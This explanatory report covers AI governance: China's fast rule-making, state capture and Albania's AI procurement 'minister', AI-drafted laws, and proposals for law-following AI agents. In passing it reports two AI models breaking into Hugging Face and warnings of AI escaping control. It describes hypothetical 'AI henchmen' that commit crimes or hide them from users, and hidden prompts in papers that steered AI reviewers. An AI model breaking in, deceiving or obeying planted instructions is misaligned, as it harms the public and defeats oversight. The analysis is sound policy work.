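The first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values". The chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, refuses to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A regulator that tests for such content is enforcing censorship, however efficiently it does so.

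### Four months from draft to force

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023. The final version followed on 13 July and took effect on 15 August (Cai and Zhu, 2023, *Comparative analysis of the 'Interim Administrative Provisions'*), 126 days after the draft. At the current rate METR reports, the length of tasks AI can complete would only about double in that time.

| Rule | First draft | In force | Full months |
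|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 |
| Deepfakes | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 11 |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments | September 2022 | January 2026 | 39 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 |

The 2023 measures were fast even for China. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls the three months between draft and final text unusually quick. Officials had a head start because they could reuse much of the deepfake rule. That rule had taken far longer than its 11 months suggest, since concerns about deepfakes had moved through the bureaucracy from 2017 to 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

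The Cybersecurity Law amendments, which needed the legislature's approval, took as long as the EU's AI Act. China's cabinet announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a general AI law. In November 2026, 41 months later, officials were still promising to speed up AI legislation. China is faster mostly when ministries can act without the legislature. American agencies can also make rules without a new vote, but they spend years preparing for lawsuits. Chinese courts cannot strike down a ministry's measures, so the CAC has no such reason to delay.

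### What changed in the 2023 measures

The final text was much lighter than the draft, as Zhang's comparison shows:

| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and business use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public cannot use the service |
| Accuracy of answers | Providers must ensure it | Providers must take suitable steps to improve it |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months | No fixed deadline |
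| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or end their service | A warning or limited features may be enough |

Some of these changes fixed mistakes. No developer could guarantee that a chatbot would always be accurate, and Sheehan had called that duty a "potentially insurmountable hurdle". Companies and scholars pointed out the problem publicly, and the ministries corrected the rule within three months. But companies could have obeyed the ban on profiling, and removing it saved them money and left users with less privacy.

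Zhang attributes the lighter text mainly to other parts of the government. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but six more agencies signed the final version. They included the planning agency and the industry and science ministries, all of which promote AI. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise notes that the CAC was less prominent in the final version. Both infer this from the documents, since the ministries negotiated in private.

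The economy probably strengthened the case for lighter rules. Youth unemployment had passed 20% that June, and a government crackdown on technology companies had wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value since 2020. One Chinese legal scholar argued that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to national security.

### Do Chinese companies capture their regulators?

Chinese companies influence the law. Sheehan describes how Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, popularised the bland term "deep synthesis" as a replacement for "deepfakes", and regulators put it in the title of the 2022 rule. In a more serious case described by Zhang, the legislature dropped most of the eight detailed data protection provisions in a 2017 draft of the E-Commerce Law after companies lobbied hard.

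But China does better than the United States on the test of independence from industry. No Chinese company could do what Leading the Future did to Alex Bores. In November 2020, after Jack Ma, the founder of the financial technology company Ant Group, criticised regulators in a speech, they stopped the company from selling its shares to the public. The sale was two days away and would have been the largest in history. Over the next two years, the government brought cases against many of the country's richest companies.

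But the government also has a stake in AI. It invests in AI companies, supplies some of them with data and buys their products, especially facial recognition. Zhang concludes that the government therefore has little commitment to strict rules, and that the 2023 measures did very little to protect the public while they signaled to investors that AI was safe to fund. A regulator whose government wants the industry to grow may be lenient even if no company lobbies it.

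The same goal can influence judges. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court gave copyright protection to an image a man had made with an AI model. The presiding judge said in an interview that this would encourage people to use AI creatively and help the technology develop. The decision is defensible, since the man had chosen his prompts and settings carefully. But a judge who sees the industry's growth as part of her job is less likely to rule against the industry when it causes serious harm.

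### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, China has required providers of AI tools to put a visible label on content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. The hidden label remains if someone crops out the visible one. Someone determined to deceive can delete the metadata too, although the rule forbids this.

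The Cybersecurity Law amendments took effect in January 2026. They added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethics rules and monitoring risks, but gives developers no specific duties. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of the law to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI companions, chatbots designed to form emotional relationships with users. A University of Cologne blog calls the measures the first national rules of this kind and notes that they treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. They came less than four months after the first draft, but California's legislature acted sooner, passing a law on companion chatbots six months before China issued its measures.

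On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use a Chinese model over the internet (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). It would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve the armed forces or critical infrastructure (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

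Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that officials describe the draft as routine and not aimed at any country. But EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies had to register some transfers in advance from the day the draft came out. As with the American limits on the H20 chip, this gave companies no time to move technology abroad first. It also bound them before they could comment on the requirement.

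China's planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for every stage of a model's life. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, said the government would regularly assess how well its rules worked and revise outdated clauses, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes", where they could test products under looser rules.

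### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

Two weeks later, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an unusually strong warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", when AI abilities rise extremely fast, 青原 warns that AI could develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. 青原 also complains that international rules take years to negotiate and that governments respond only after a danger has spread.

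*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The post cautions that the essay may be only the journal's view, and that it does not call for AI development to slow down. Beijing had earlier dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

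The essay is mainly about relations between countries. It criticises unnamed states for unilateral export controls, a month after China proposed its own. It calls for AI to remain under human control, but does not explain who should check whether a Chinese company's model is. An earlier commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), accepts that loss of control is a real danger and presents the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that American rules are too lax. The public knew about that break-in because OpenAI had disclosed it.

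### Has China solved the pacing problem?

Sheehan makes the best case for China's method. Officials who write a series of narrow rules learn from each one, and can replace a bad rule without reopening a statute. Technical experts at a research academy under the industry ministry help the CAC with the details. Companies find the frequent changes confusing, but regulators accept this. The method is close to what Collingridge recommended, because a narrow rule is easier to reverse than a long statute.

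Chinese officials do not believe they have solved the problem. In September 2026, the minister of state security called for the swift creation of a system to control AI risks, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds that the technology is outpacing existing laws.

The more serious weakness is that leaders are slow to learn of mistakes. Chinese officials depend on their superiors for promotion, so they have a reason to withhold bad news. Zhang describes a "chronic information deficit" in the system. Leaders act forcefully once they recognise a crisis, but often too late to avoid serious damage, as with COVID-19 and the property market. She expects the same with AI, where the worst harm may be hard to reverse by the time it is obvious.

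Suppose a warning about a dangerous model must pass through four levels of officials, each with a 70% chance of passing it on. It would reach the country's leaders only 24% of the time (0.7^4). If a newspaper had a separate 50% chance of publishing the warning, the leaders would hear it 62% of the time. Censorship removes that second route. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. The authorities withdrew the reprimand in March, after he died of the disease.

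Chinese journalists can still expose some problems. Their reports on apps that set dangerously short delivery times for food couriers helped add worker protections to the 2021 rule on algorithms. Courts can also be useful in ordinary disputes. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion making providers of generative AI liable when they are at fault. Developers must take more care when their AI is more autonomous.

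In these cases the wrongdoer is a company. Judges are poorly placed to rule against the party's own use of AI, because they work under close party supervision. Zhang quotes a saying among Chinese lawyers that the law decides small cases and politics decides major ones. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reported that police in the Xinjiang region were using a data system that flagged people for investigation over lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity. The 2023 measures would not cover such a system, because it is not a service for the public. A person it wrongly flagged could not expect help from a newspaper or a judge.

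China therefore corrects its mistakes selectively. In 2023, the ministries quickly fixed a duty that would have hurt AI companies, and after businesses complained, the CAC proposed looser limits on sending data abroad. Both mistakes threatened economic growth, and the people affected could reach officials. A mistake that harms the party's critics, or one that would embarrass a minister, may last for years. Being able to issue a rule in four months does not solve this problem, because the rule may be a bad one.

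Accidents at AI companies will be an early test of whether this is changing. Wang said developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, but did not say to whom. If they tell only officials, the government may learn of a dangerous model in time to act, but journalists and judges will not be able to ask why if it fails to do so.

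## Albania's AI minister and other attempts to automate government

A country that doesn't trust its officials could give some of their work to an AI system. Albania announced a plan to do this in September 2025, when its prime minister named an AI system minister for public procurement, the purchase of goods, services and construction with public money. The usefulness of such a system depends on the kind of corruption involved, because bribed clerks and bribed legislators do different kinds of damage.

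### What happens when companies buy laws

In state capture, firms have power over the state because they pay to shape the laws themselves. Corruption usually brings to mind a bureaucrat who extorts bribes from powerless people and firms, as Hellman and Kaufmann note in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*.

The best-known attempt to measure state capture, *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000), used interviews with managers of about 3,000 companies in 22 formerly communist countries. The interviewers asked how much six practices had affected each business: the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, criminal judgments and commercial judgments; the misuse of central bank funds; and illegal donations to political parties. Each country's score is the share of companies that reported a significant effect, averaged across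 the six practices. Azerbaijan scored 41%, Russia 32% and Hungary 7%. Belarus scored only 8%, but it was already a dictatorship. The index measures how far companies have bought influence over the state, so a low score may just mean that the ruler doesn't sell it.

The managers also reported whether firms like theirs paid officials to influence new laws and regulations. The firms that paid were often new private companies, while large older firms with ties to the state had influence without paying. The paying firms grew much faster than their competitors and felt surer of their property and contracts, but only where capture was widespread.

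Other companies did worse in the high-capture countries, where businesses as a whole grew more slowly and those that had not bought protection were less confident that the state would respect their property. Officials there were selling to individual companies what a state should provide to everyone, such as courts that enforce contracts, and the profits gave them a reason to keep the courts bad.

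The survey cannot prove that bought laws caused the slow growth, since a badly run country may suffer from both. Successful firms may also have had more money for bribes, but that would not explain why firms that paid them did no better where capture was rare.

Companies gained nothing measurable from ordinary bribes, such as those paid to get a permit or avoid a fine. In Albania in 1999, these bribes were a bigger problem than state capture. The country's state capture score of 16% counted as low, but its companies reported spending about 4% of their revenue on ordinary bribes, which was above average. If the same were true today, replacing clerks with AI would be a sensible place to start.

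### A minister without legal powers

Diella, named after the Albanian word for sun, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for certificates and permits. The National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama said Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders from the ministries, and that tenders would become "100% free of corruption". Albania hopes to join the EU by 2030, and corruption is one of the main obstacles. The government did not explain who would supervise the system or how it would prevent manipulation.

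Diella's appointment had little legal basis. Parliament passed no statute giving Diella powers, and the appointment rested on clauses in two presidential decrees, one appointing Rama and the other his cabinet. The clauses made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike them down.

The court rejected the request in October 2026, nearly 13 months after the decrees. In its announcement, reprinted in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court declared that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. But it rejected the request because it found that it had no authority to review the clauses. It can review general rules, but these clauses affected only Rama. It can settle disputes between institutions,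 but the 39 members were not a party to one. It can also review whether a minister is eligible for office, but it held that Diella was not an office-holder.

In its full reasons, published in November, the court described Diella as a tool for processing data in tenders, with no legal capacity of its own. The rules on ministers' eligibility and conflicts of interest therefore do not apply to it, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two dissenting judges would have struck down the clauses.

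The ruling is useful because it makes a person answerable for whatever Diella does. A losing bidder might be able to challenge a contract by showing that the responsible official had left the decision to software. But the decrees remain in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026), so Rama can keep calling the system a minister without meeting the requirements for one.

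### The investigation of Diella's builders

The agency that built Diella controlled it in practice. In December 2025, a court placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest at the request of Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, who suspected them of rigging tenders. The investigation also concerns alleged cooperation with a criminal group, according to a report by the journalism network OCCRP, relayed in 24 ore's *OCCRP*. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency was still under investigation in September 2026.

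Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The allegations against the agency are narrower. They concern how it awarded contracts, and could be true even if Diella played no part. They still show a gap in the plan, because the agency awards valuable contracts for software and equipment across much of the government, and it would also run the system meant to keep such contracts free of corruption.

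Prosecutors from an office that Albania set up in 2019, as part of a court reform, brought the suspicions to light. In autumn 2025 they also charged the deputy prime minister with favouring companies in road tenders, which she denied. If these accusations are true, corruption in Albanian procurement involves officials far more senior than clerks.

By late 2026, AI's role in procurement was still mostly a plan. Rama told the United Nations in September that Diella was meant to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), a vaguer aim than corruption-free tenders. In November he said in Paris that he wanted procurement to run entirely on AI, as 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reports. A week later he presented a centralised purchasing system in which AI "will" analyse risk, according to the headline of Koha Jonë's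 *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026).

Diella, still with the title of minister, introduced the same reform in a video message, according to 24 ore's *Më pak burokraci*. A second assistant, Gjoni, is to join it soon (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement in autumn "next year", according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government notice that probably refers to 2027. On that timetable, Diella will have held the title for about two years before AI becomes a regular part of procurement.

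### AI that drafts laws and regulations

A procurement system applies rules that people have written, but some governments want AI to write the rules as well. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre as an early example. In 2023, a councillor there asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. He submitted the text without changing it, his colleagues passed it unanimously, and he revealed its origin only after it had become law. ChatGPT had also added a 30-day deadline for replacing the meters, which the councillor had not requested. The deadline was a reasonable idea, but the council adopted it without knowing that it came from an AI.

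The UAE, which was seeking American AI chips at the time, announced a far larger plan in April 2025. Its cabinet approved an office to connect the country's laws with court rulings and data on public services. AI would then track each law's effects and suggest amendments. Before the system was running, the government predicted it would make lawmaking 70% faster.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Transportation Department, which writes safety rules for aircraft and gas pipelines, planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The department aimed to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its top lawyer reportedly told staff that rules did not need to be perfect or even very good, saying, "We want good enough." In a demonstration, Gemini quickly produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but lacked the text that would enter the federal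 code.

Another American project used AI to remove rules. In July 2025, the Washington Post reported that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had built a tool to identify regulations that no statute required. DOGE hoped to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026, but agencies fell far short of that target.

| Project | Reported use | Evidence on speed | Evidence on quality |
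|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre | One ordinance, in force since 2023 | A draft in seconds | Unanimous vote, but councillors did not know its origin |
| UAE | An office to run the project | Forecast of 70% | None in the announcement |
| US Transportation Department | A draft aviation rule, unpublished in January 2026 | Target of 30 days | Rule text missing from a demonstration |
| DOGE tool | Review of 1,083 sections of housing rules | Under two weeks | Staff found that it had misread some laws |

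The evidence on the quality of AI drafts is weak and comes from outdated models. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but none of these projects ran the obvious test of comparing AI drafts with human drafts of the same rule.

Faster drafting may also save less time than it seems to. Suppose an American rule takes 48 months, and officials spend eight of them writing it. If AI cuts the writing time by 70%, they save 5.6 months, or about 12% of the total. Most of the remaining time goes to consultation, review and preparing for lawsuits. AI could help officials sort comments too, but then people outside the government would depend on it to represent their objections fairly. The UAE has fewer of these steps because its Federal National Council can only advise on laws. It may therefore gain more speed than an American agency could, but with fewer people able to catch a bad draft.

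### Power moves to whoever sets up the system

*Albania's AI Turn* (Hasanaliaj, 2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape a government's decisions. In procurement, it is largely whoever chooses the settings for scoring bids. Suppose two companies bid to build a school. The system gives the cheaper bid 100 points for price and the more expensive one proportionally fewer, and it also scores each company's experience.

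| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €10 million | €12 million |
| Price score | 100 | 83 |
| Experience score | 50 | 90 |
| Total if price counts for 80% | **90** | 85 |
| Total if price counts for 60% | 80 | **86** |

Changing the weight of price from 80% to 60% moves the contract to Company B and costs the public €2 million. The system follows its instructions for both companies, and no clerk takes a bribe. The change is also easy to defend, because experience matters when building a school. If the same setting applies to 500 tenders a year, a company that would once have had to bribe dozens of clerks needs to influence only the person who sets the weight.

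An official can also decide the result before the system receives any bids, by writing a specification that only one company can meet. After the award, another official can agree to pay the winner more. The ministry also awards the contract for the AI itself, and the supplier may be able to change the model's behavior through an ordinary software update.

Moving the opportunity for corruption is still worthwhile if it becomes smaller or easier to watch. The closest good evidence comes from online tendering, which makes it harder for local officials to keep out unwanted bidders. In a 2016 study of public works in India and Indonesia, Sean Lewis-Faupel and colleagues found that online tendering led to more winning bidders from outside the region. Roads in India improved and projects in Indonesia had fewer delays, but the governments did not pay lower prices. So even simple automation can improve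 public works, though it may not save the money that corruption was thought to cost.

Mistakes also spread further when one system replaces many officials. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, although many had worked irregularly. It unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. Ministers wanted savings, and officials who knew about the legal problem did not stop the scheme, though nobody had bribed anyone.

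Kolt expects a similar weakness in AI that writes and applies law. Most such systems will probably use models from a few companies, so a bias in one model could influence a statute, the regulations under it and the judgments that interpret it. He calls this a "legal monoculture". A second reader can normally catch some of the errors in a draft, but not those caused by a bias that both readers share.

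### Law at machine speed

Kolt focuses mainly on superintelligence, meaning AI that generally outperforms people at intellectual and economically valuable work. He argues that such systems could undermine the rule of law even if they wrote technically excellent rules.

One danger is that the law becomes unstable. AI could address the pacing problem by updating rules every day, but people have to know what the law is before they can follow it, and a builder who plans a two-year project around today's fire code needs that code to last. A government could let AI prepare amendments continuously but bring them into force only on fixed dates, say twice a year, giving up some speed for stability.

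Intelligibility is harder to protect. Kolt worries about AI judgments whose reasoning people cannot follow, and about duties that only a machine could meet, such as guarding against an enormous number of risks. He accepts that AI might also make the law more consistent and so easier to predict. But if nobody understands a rule, even a consistent one, citizens must depend on the system to explain it. Legislators who cannot follow a draft will also struggle to notice a clause that favours one company.

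Automation could also bring "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities detect and punish every offence. Lawmakers have set many penalties assuming that most offenders escape. Suppose a driver commits ten minor parking offences a year, each with a €200 fine, and wardens catch 1% of them. The driver pays €20 a year on average. If cameras catch all ten, the driver pays €2,000, a hundredfold increase that lawmakers never approved. They could cut the fine to €2, but they would have to search thousands of old laws for every penalty that needs the same correction.

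Kolt is more concerned about unjust laws. People have often changed such laws by breaking them openly, and perfect enforcement could stop these protests before they spread. It would also give great power to whoever controls the enforcement system, whether an authoritarian government or a company that directs its AI to overlook certain laws.

In a captured state, efficient enforcement could make things worse. If a company has bought a law that keeps out its competitors, a lazy or bribable inspector may still let some of them trade, whereas an AI that enforced the law strictly would close them all down. AI agents that refuse unlawful orders would not help, because the order to close these businesses would be lawful.

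Most of this is prediction, and much of it assumes that governments give AI far more freedom than Albania has given it. But the concern about control already applies to a tender system with two adjustable weights, so it does not depend on superintelligence.

### Can a machine be easier to check than an official?

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that a system is easier to inspect than an official's mind. A government can publish the system's code and instructions, log every decision and let outsiders test it. An auditor could rerun 1,000 old tenders with the bidders' names swapped. If the president's cousin wins under his own name but loses under another, something is wrong. An auditor can't test an official this way, because the official would remember the case from the first time.

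Ukraine has no AI minister, but since 2016 its procurement system, Prozorro, has published bids and contracts for most public purchases, and volunteers use the data to look for suspicious tenders. Brazil's federal audit court uses a program called Alice to read new tender notices and alert its auditors to problems. Because the court runs Alice, a corrupt ministry cannot simply switch it off.

For an AI system that awards contracts to be easier to check than an official, several conditions would have to hold:

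- The government publishes the scoring rules before bids arrive, and records who approved each change.
- A body outside the ministry keeps a copy of the logs, so that nobody can quietly edit them.
- Auditors can run the exact version of the model that made the decision.
- The agency that operates the system does not choose or pay the auditors.
- Auditors also examine the specifications, later changes to contracts, and the purchase of the AI itself.
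- A losing bidder can appeal to a person with the power to cancel the award.

The condition about versions is hard to meet for a system like Diella, which depends on foreign companies' models. Albania can publish its own instructions but not OpenAI's model, and suppliers regularly retire old versions. Albania could ask for long-term access in the contract or use an open-weight model that it stores itself. Auditors would still need to rerun decisions, because a language model's explanation of a decision may not reflect what actually caused it.

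Openness also helps people cheat. In 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. A bidder who knows how a system reads documents could try the same trick. Ordinary software with simple scoring rules would resist this better than a language model, so a government may be wise to use AI only to flag suspicious bids and leave the scoring to a published formula.

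All these safeguards require someone who can defy the government. Albania has prosecutors who have charged senior politicians, so an auditor's findings there could lead to prosecutions. In a country where the ruling party controls the auditors and the courts, published logs might still help journalists, but only if the government lets them report what they find.

Auditing an AI that drafts laws is harder than auditing one that awards contracts, because there is no correct answer to compare with the result. An auditor can check whether the best bid won, but not whether a tax exemption was fair to those who must make up the difference. The record of instructions could still be valuable. Officials who sell a clause seldom write down who paid for it, so Hellman and colleagues had to rely on anonymous managers to learn how often companies bought laws. If a ministry had to publish every request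 it made to the drafting system, people could see who had asked for the exemption and when, even if the official had agreed on the price in private and given the system an innocent reason.

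## AI built to obey the law when the law itself is bad

Albania's plan would take decisions away from officials who might be corrupt. Another proposal would leave officials in charge but give them AI agents that refuse unlawful orders. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, such as searching files, sending messages or moving money.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, should obey a broad set of laws even when their users tell them not to. Within those limits, the agents would still work loyally for their users.

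### Duties without rights

The law currently places duties on people and their organisations, so a software agent cannot break it. O'Keefe and colleagues would change this by making agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. The reverse is common; a small child, for example, has many rights and few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the main precedent for duties without rights is slavery, and they reject it as a model.

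The law would then require companies to design agents that keep to these duties. Officials could use an agent for sensitive government work only after it passed a test. Courts might also cancel regulatory orders from agents without this design, and chipmakers might build chips that run only certified agents. The proposal covers only some laws, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave the full list open, but they care far more that agents obey the constitution and laws against murder than laws against jaywalking.

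More than forty scholars discussed the proposal for law-following AI at Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some feared treating the agent as the wrongdoer would draw attention away from its developer. The proposal partly answers this objection by leaving developers liable for harm. Others doubted that anyone could fairly judge whether an agent had broken the law unless the agent had some rights, such as a right of appeal.

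Current models are probably good enough at legal reasoning to follow the law. OpenAI's o3 was earning A+ grades on law school exams by spring 2025. But a model that can interpret a law correctly may still break it. OpenAI's written rules for its models already banned illegal actions in February 2025, more than a year before two of its models broke into Hugging Face. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds that existing law could accommodate AI agents with legal duties, but doubts that they would keep obeying the law.

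### AI henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever that benefits those users. A henchman may obey many laws, but only to keep its user from getting caught, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search.

A criminal would have good reasons to prefer an AI henchman to a human one. The AI would not testify against its boss in return for a shorter sentence, and the boss could erase its memory. It might also hide its crimes from the boss, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them.

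AI henchmen, agents that would break the law for those they serve, would be more dangerous in government because the threat of a lawsuit is weaker there. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, and the prisoner permanently loses some of his sight. He could sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state would probably pay the damages. If the warden were an AI agent, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under that law, the staff honestly believed the note, and some states are immune from such claims.

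In another of their examples, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have a legal duty to disobey this order, but an AI henchman would carry it out.

### Why take the rules from law?

AI developers mostly write their models' rules of conduct themselves. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on using law instead. One branch takes the content of the rules from law, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. Another uses judges' methods of interpretation to help a model apply a vague instruction such as "respect privacy". A third copies legal relationships, such as the one between a trustee and the beneficiary whose interests the trustee must serve.

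Kolt and colleagues prefer law as a source of rules for AI mainly because of how democracies make it. Legislators debate in public, voters can remove them, and courts test the rules in real disputes and give reasons for their decisions. A company, by contrast, can write its model's rules in private. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse soldiers when users asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, because Google had tuned it to show a range of people. Many critics concluded that a few employees were building their own politics into a product used by millions.

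When a legislature amends a statute, it changes the rules for every law-following agent without having to negotiate with developers. This would help with the pacing problem. But it also means the agents' conduct can be no better than the law they follow. A company that lobbies successfully against a safety duty removes it from the rules its own agents must obey. An autocrat who controls parliament can change what thousands of government AI agents will do by passing one bill.

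Kolt and colleagues recognise this difficulty and describe legal compliance as a minimum for safe AI. The difficulty was not a major theme of the Cambridge workshop, where discussion of government focused on officials who break the law.

### One surveillance order under three laws

Suppose an interior minister tells the intelligence service's AI agents to track the movements, calls and meetings of 200 opposition politicians before an election. A law-following agent's response depends on the legal basis for the order.

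**Against existing law.** The surveillance statute requires a judge's warrant for each person, and the minister has none, so the agent refuses. The proposal handles this case best, but the minister could still try to trick the agents by forging warrants or by splitting the work, asking one agent to match names to phone numbers and another to map where the phones go. The agents would therefore need a way to check warrants with the court, and someone would have to review all their tasks as a whole.

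**A disputed emergency decree.** The president declares an emergency and suspends the warrant requirement. The constitution allows this only during a war or an armed revolt. The president calls a wave of protests a revolt, and the opposition says there is no revolt.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should decide such a case. An agent could rely on its own reading of the constitution, but if agents across the government adopted an unusual reading, they might destabilise the legal system. An agent could instead predict how a court would rule if free of improper influences such as bribery, but many disputes about executive power never reach a court. In the United States, the president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If these bound AI agents too, the president who wanted the surveillance would decide whether it was lawful.

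Besides predicting how courts will rule, the agent has to weigh the harm of each possible mistake. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that the courts will strike down the decree, and that unlawful surveillance would do five times as much harm as wrongly delaying lawful surveillance. It should refuse whenever the chance of illegality exceeds one in six (1 ÷ (1 + 5)), as it does here. If delay were instead five times as harmful, it should refuse only above five in six and would therefore comply, so whoever sets this ratio largely decides whether the agent carries out the decree before a court rules.

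A fast court would reduce the problem. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one judge could change the behaviour of every agent in the country, so they suggest sending disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random. If the panel ruled within a day, the agent would have little need to rely on its own estimate. The panel would also need to be independent of the president.

South Korea faced a similar dispute on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The deputy head of the intelligence service later testified that a military commander had asked him to help locate politicians on a list, and that he had not helped. Yoon denied ordering arrests. Parliament voted to end martial law within three hours, but the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had acted unlawfully and remove him. An AI agent asked to locate the same politicians that night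 would have had to decide whether to help long before the court ruled.

If parliament passes a law that lets the service monitor, without a warrant, any politician suspected of foreign links, and the constitutional court upholds it, a law-following agent no longer has a legal reason to refuse. It therefore obeys the minister and tracks all 200 people. If the statute requires the service to monitor them, refusing could itself be unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law sometimes compels immoral acts.

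A parliamentary vote is not always evidence of consent. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The government had already arrested many Communist members or driven them into hiding. An AI agent that checked only whether the bill had enough votes would have missed the coercion.

### Is an extremely unjust law still law?

Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher who had been Germany's justice minister in the 1920s, argued in a 1946 essay on Nazi law that judges should normally apply even unjust statutes, because people need to be able to rely on the law. He made two exceptions, now known as Radbruch's formula: a statute must give way when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable, and a statute that deliberately abandons equality, which he considered the core of justice, is not law.

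In 1992, Germany's highest criminal court relied on the formula when it upheld the convictions of two former East German border guards who had shot a man climbing the Berlin Wall. The guards had argued that East German law permitted the shooting.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected Radbruch's approach in a 1958 article. He discussed the case of a German woman who reported her husband to the Nazi authorities in 1944 for insulting Hitler. A court sentenced the husband to death, but the authorities apparently sent him to the front instead. After the war, another court convicted the woman of unlawfully depriving him of his freedom.

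Hart believed that the postwar court had declared the Nazi statute void. Later research showed that it had not, but his argument does not depend on it. He thought it more honest to admit that the statute had been law and to punish the woman, if at all, under a new law that openly applied to past acts. For Hart, whether a rule is law and whether anyone should obey it are separate questions. People who confuse them may obey an evil rule just because it is valid.

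Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied in the same journal that Hart had conceded too much to the Nazis. The Nazi government had used secret laws, legalised murders after they were committed and ignored its own statutes when they were inconvenient. Fuller argued that a system run this way had largely stopped being law, whatever its aims.

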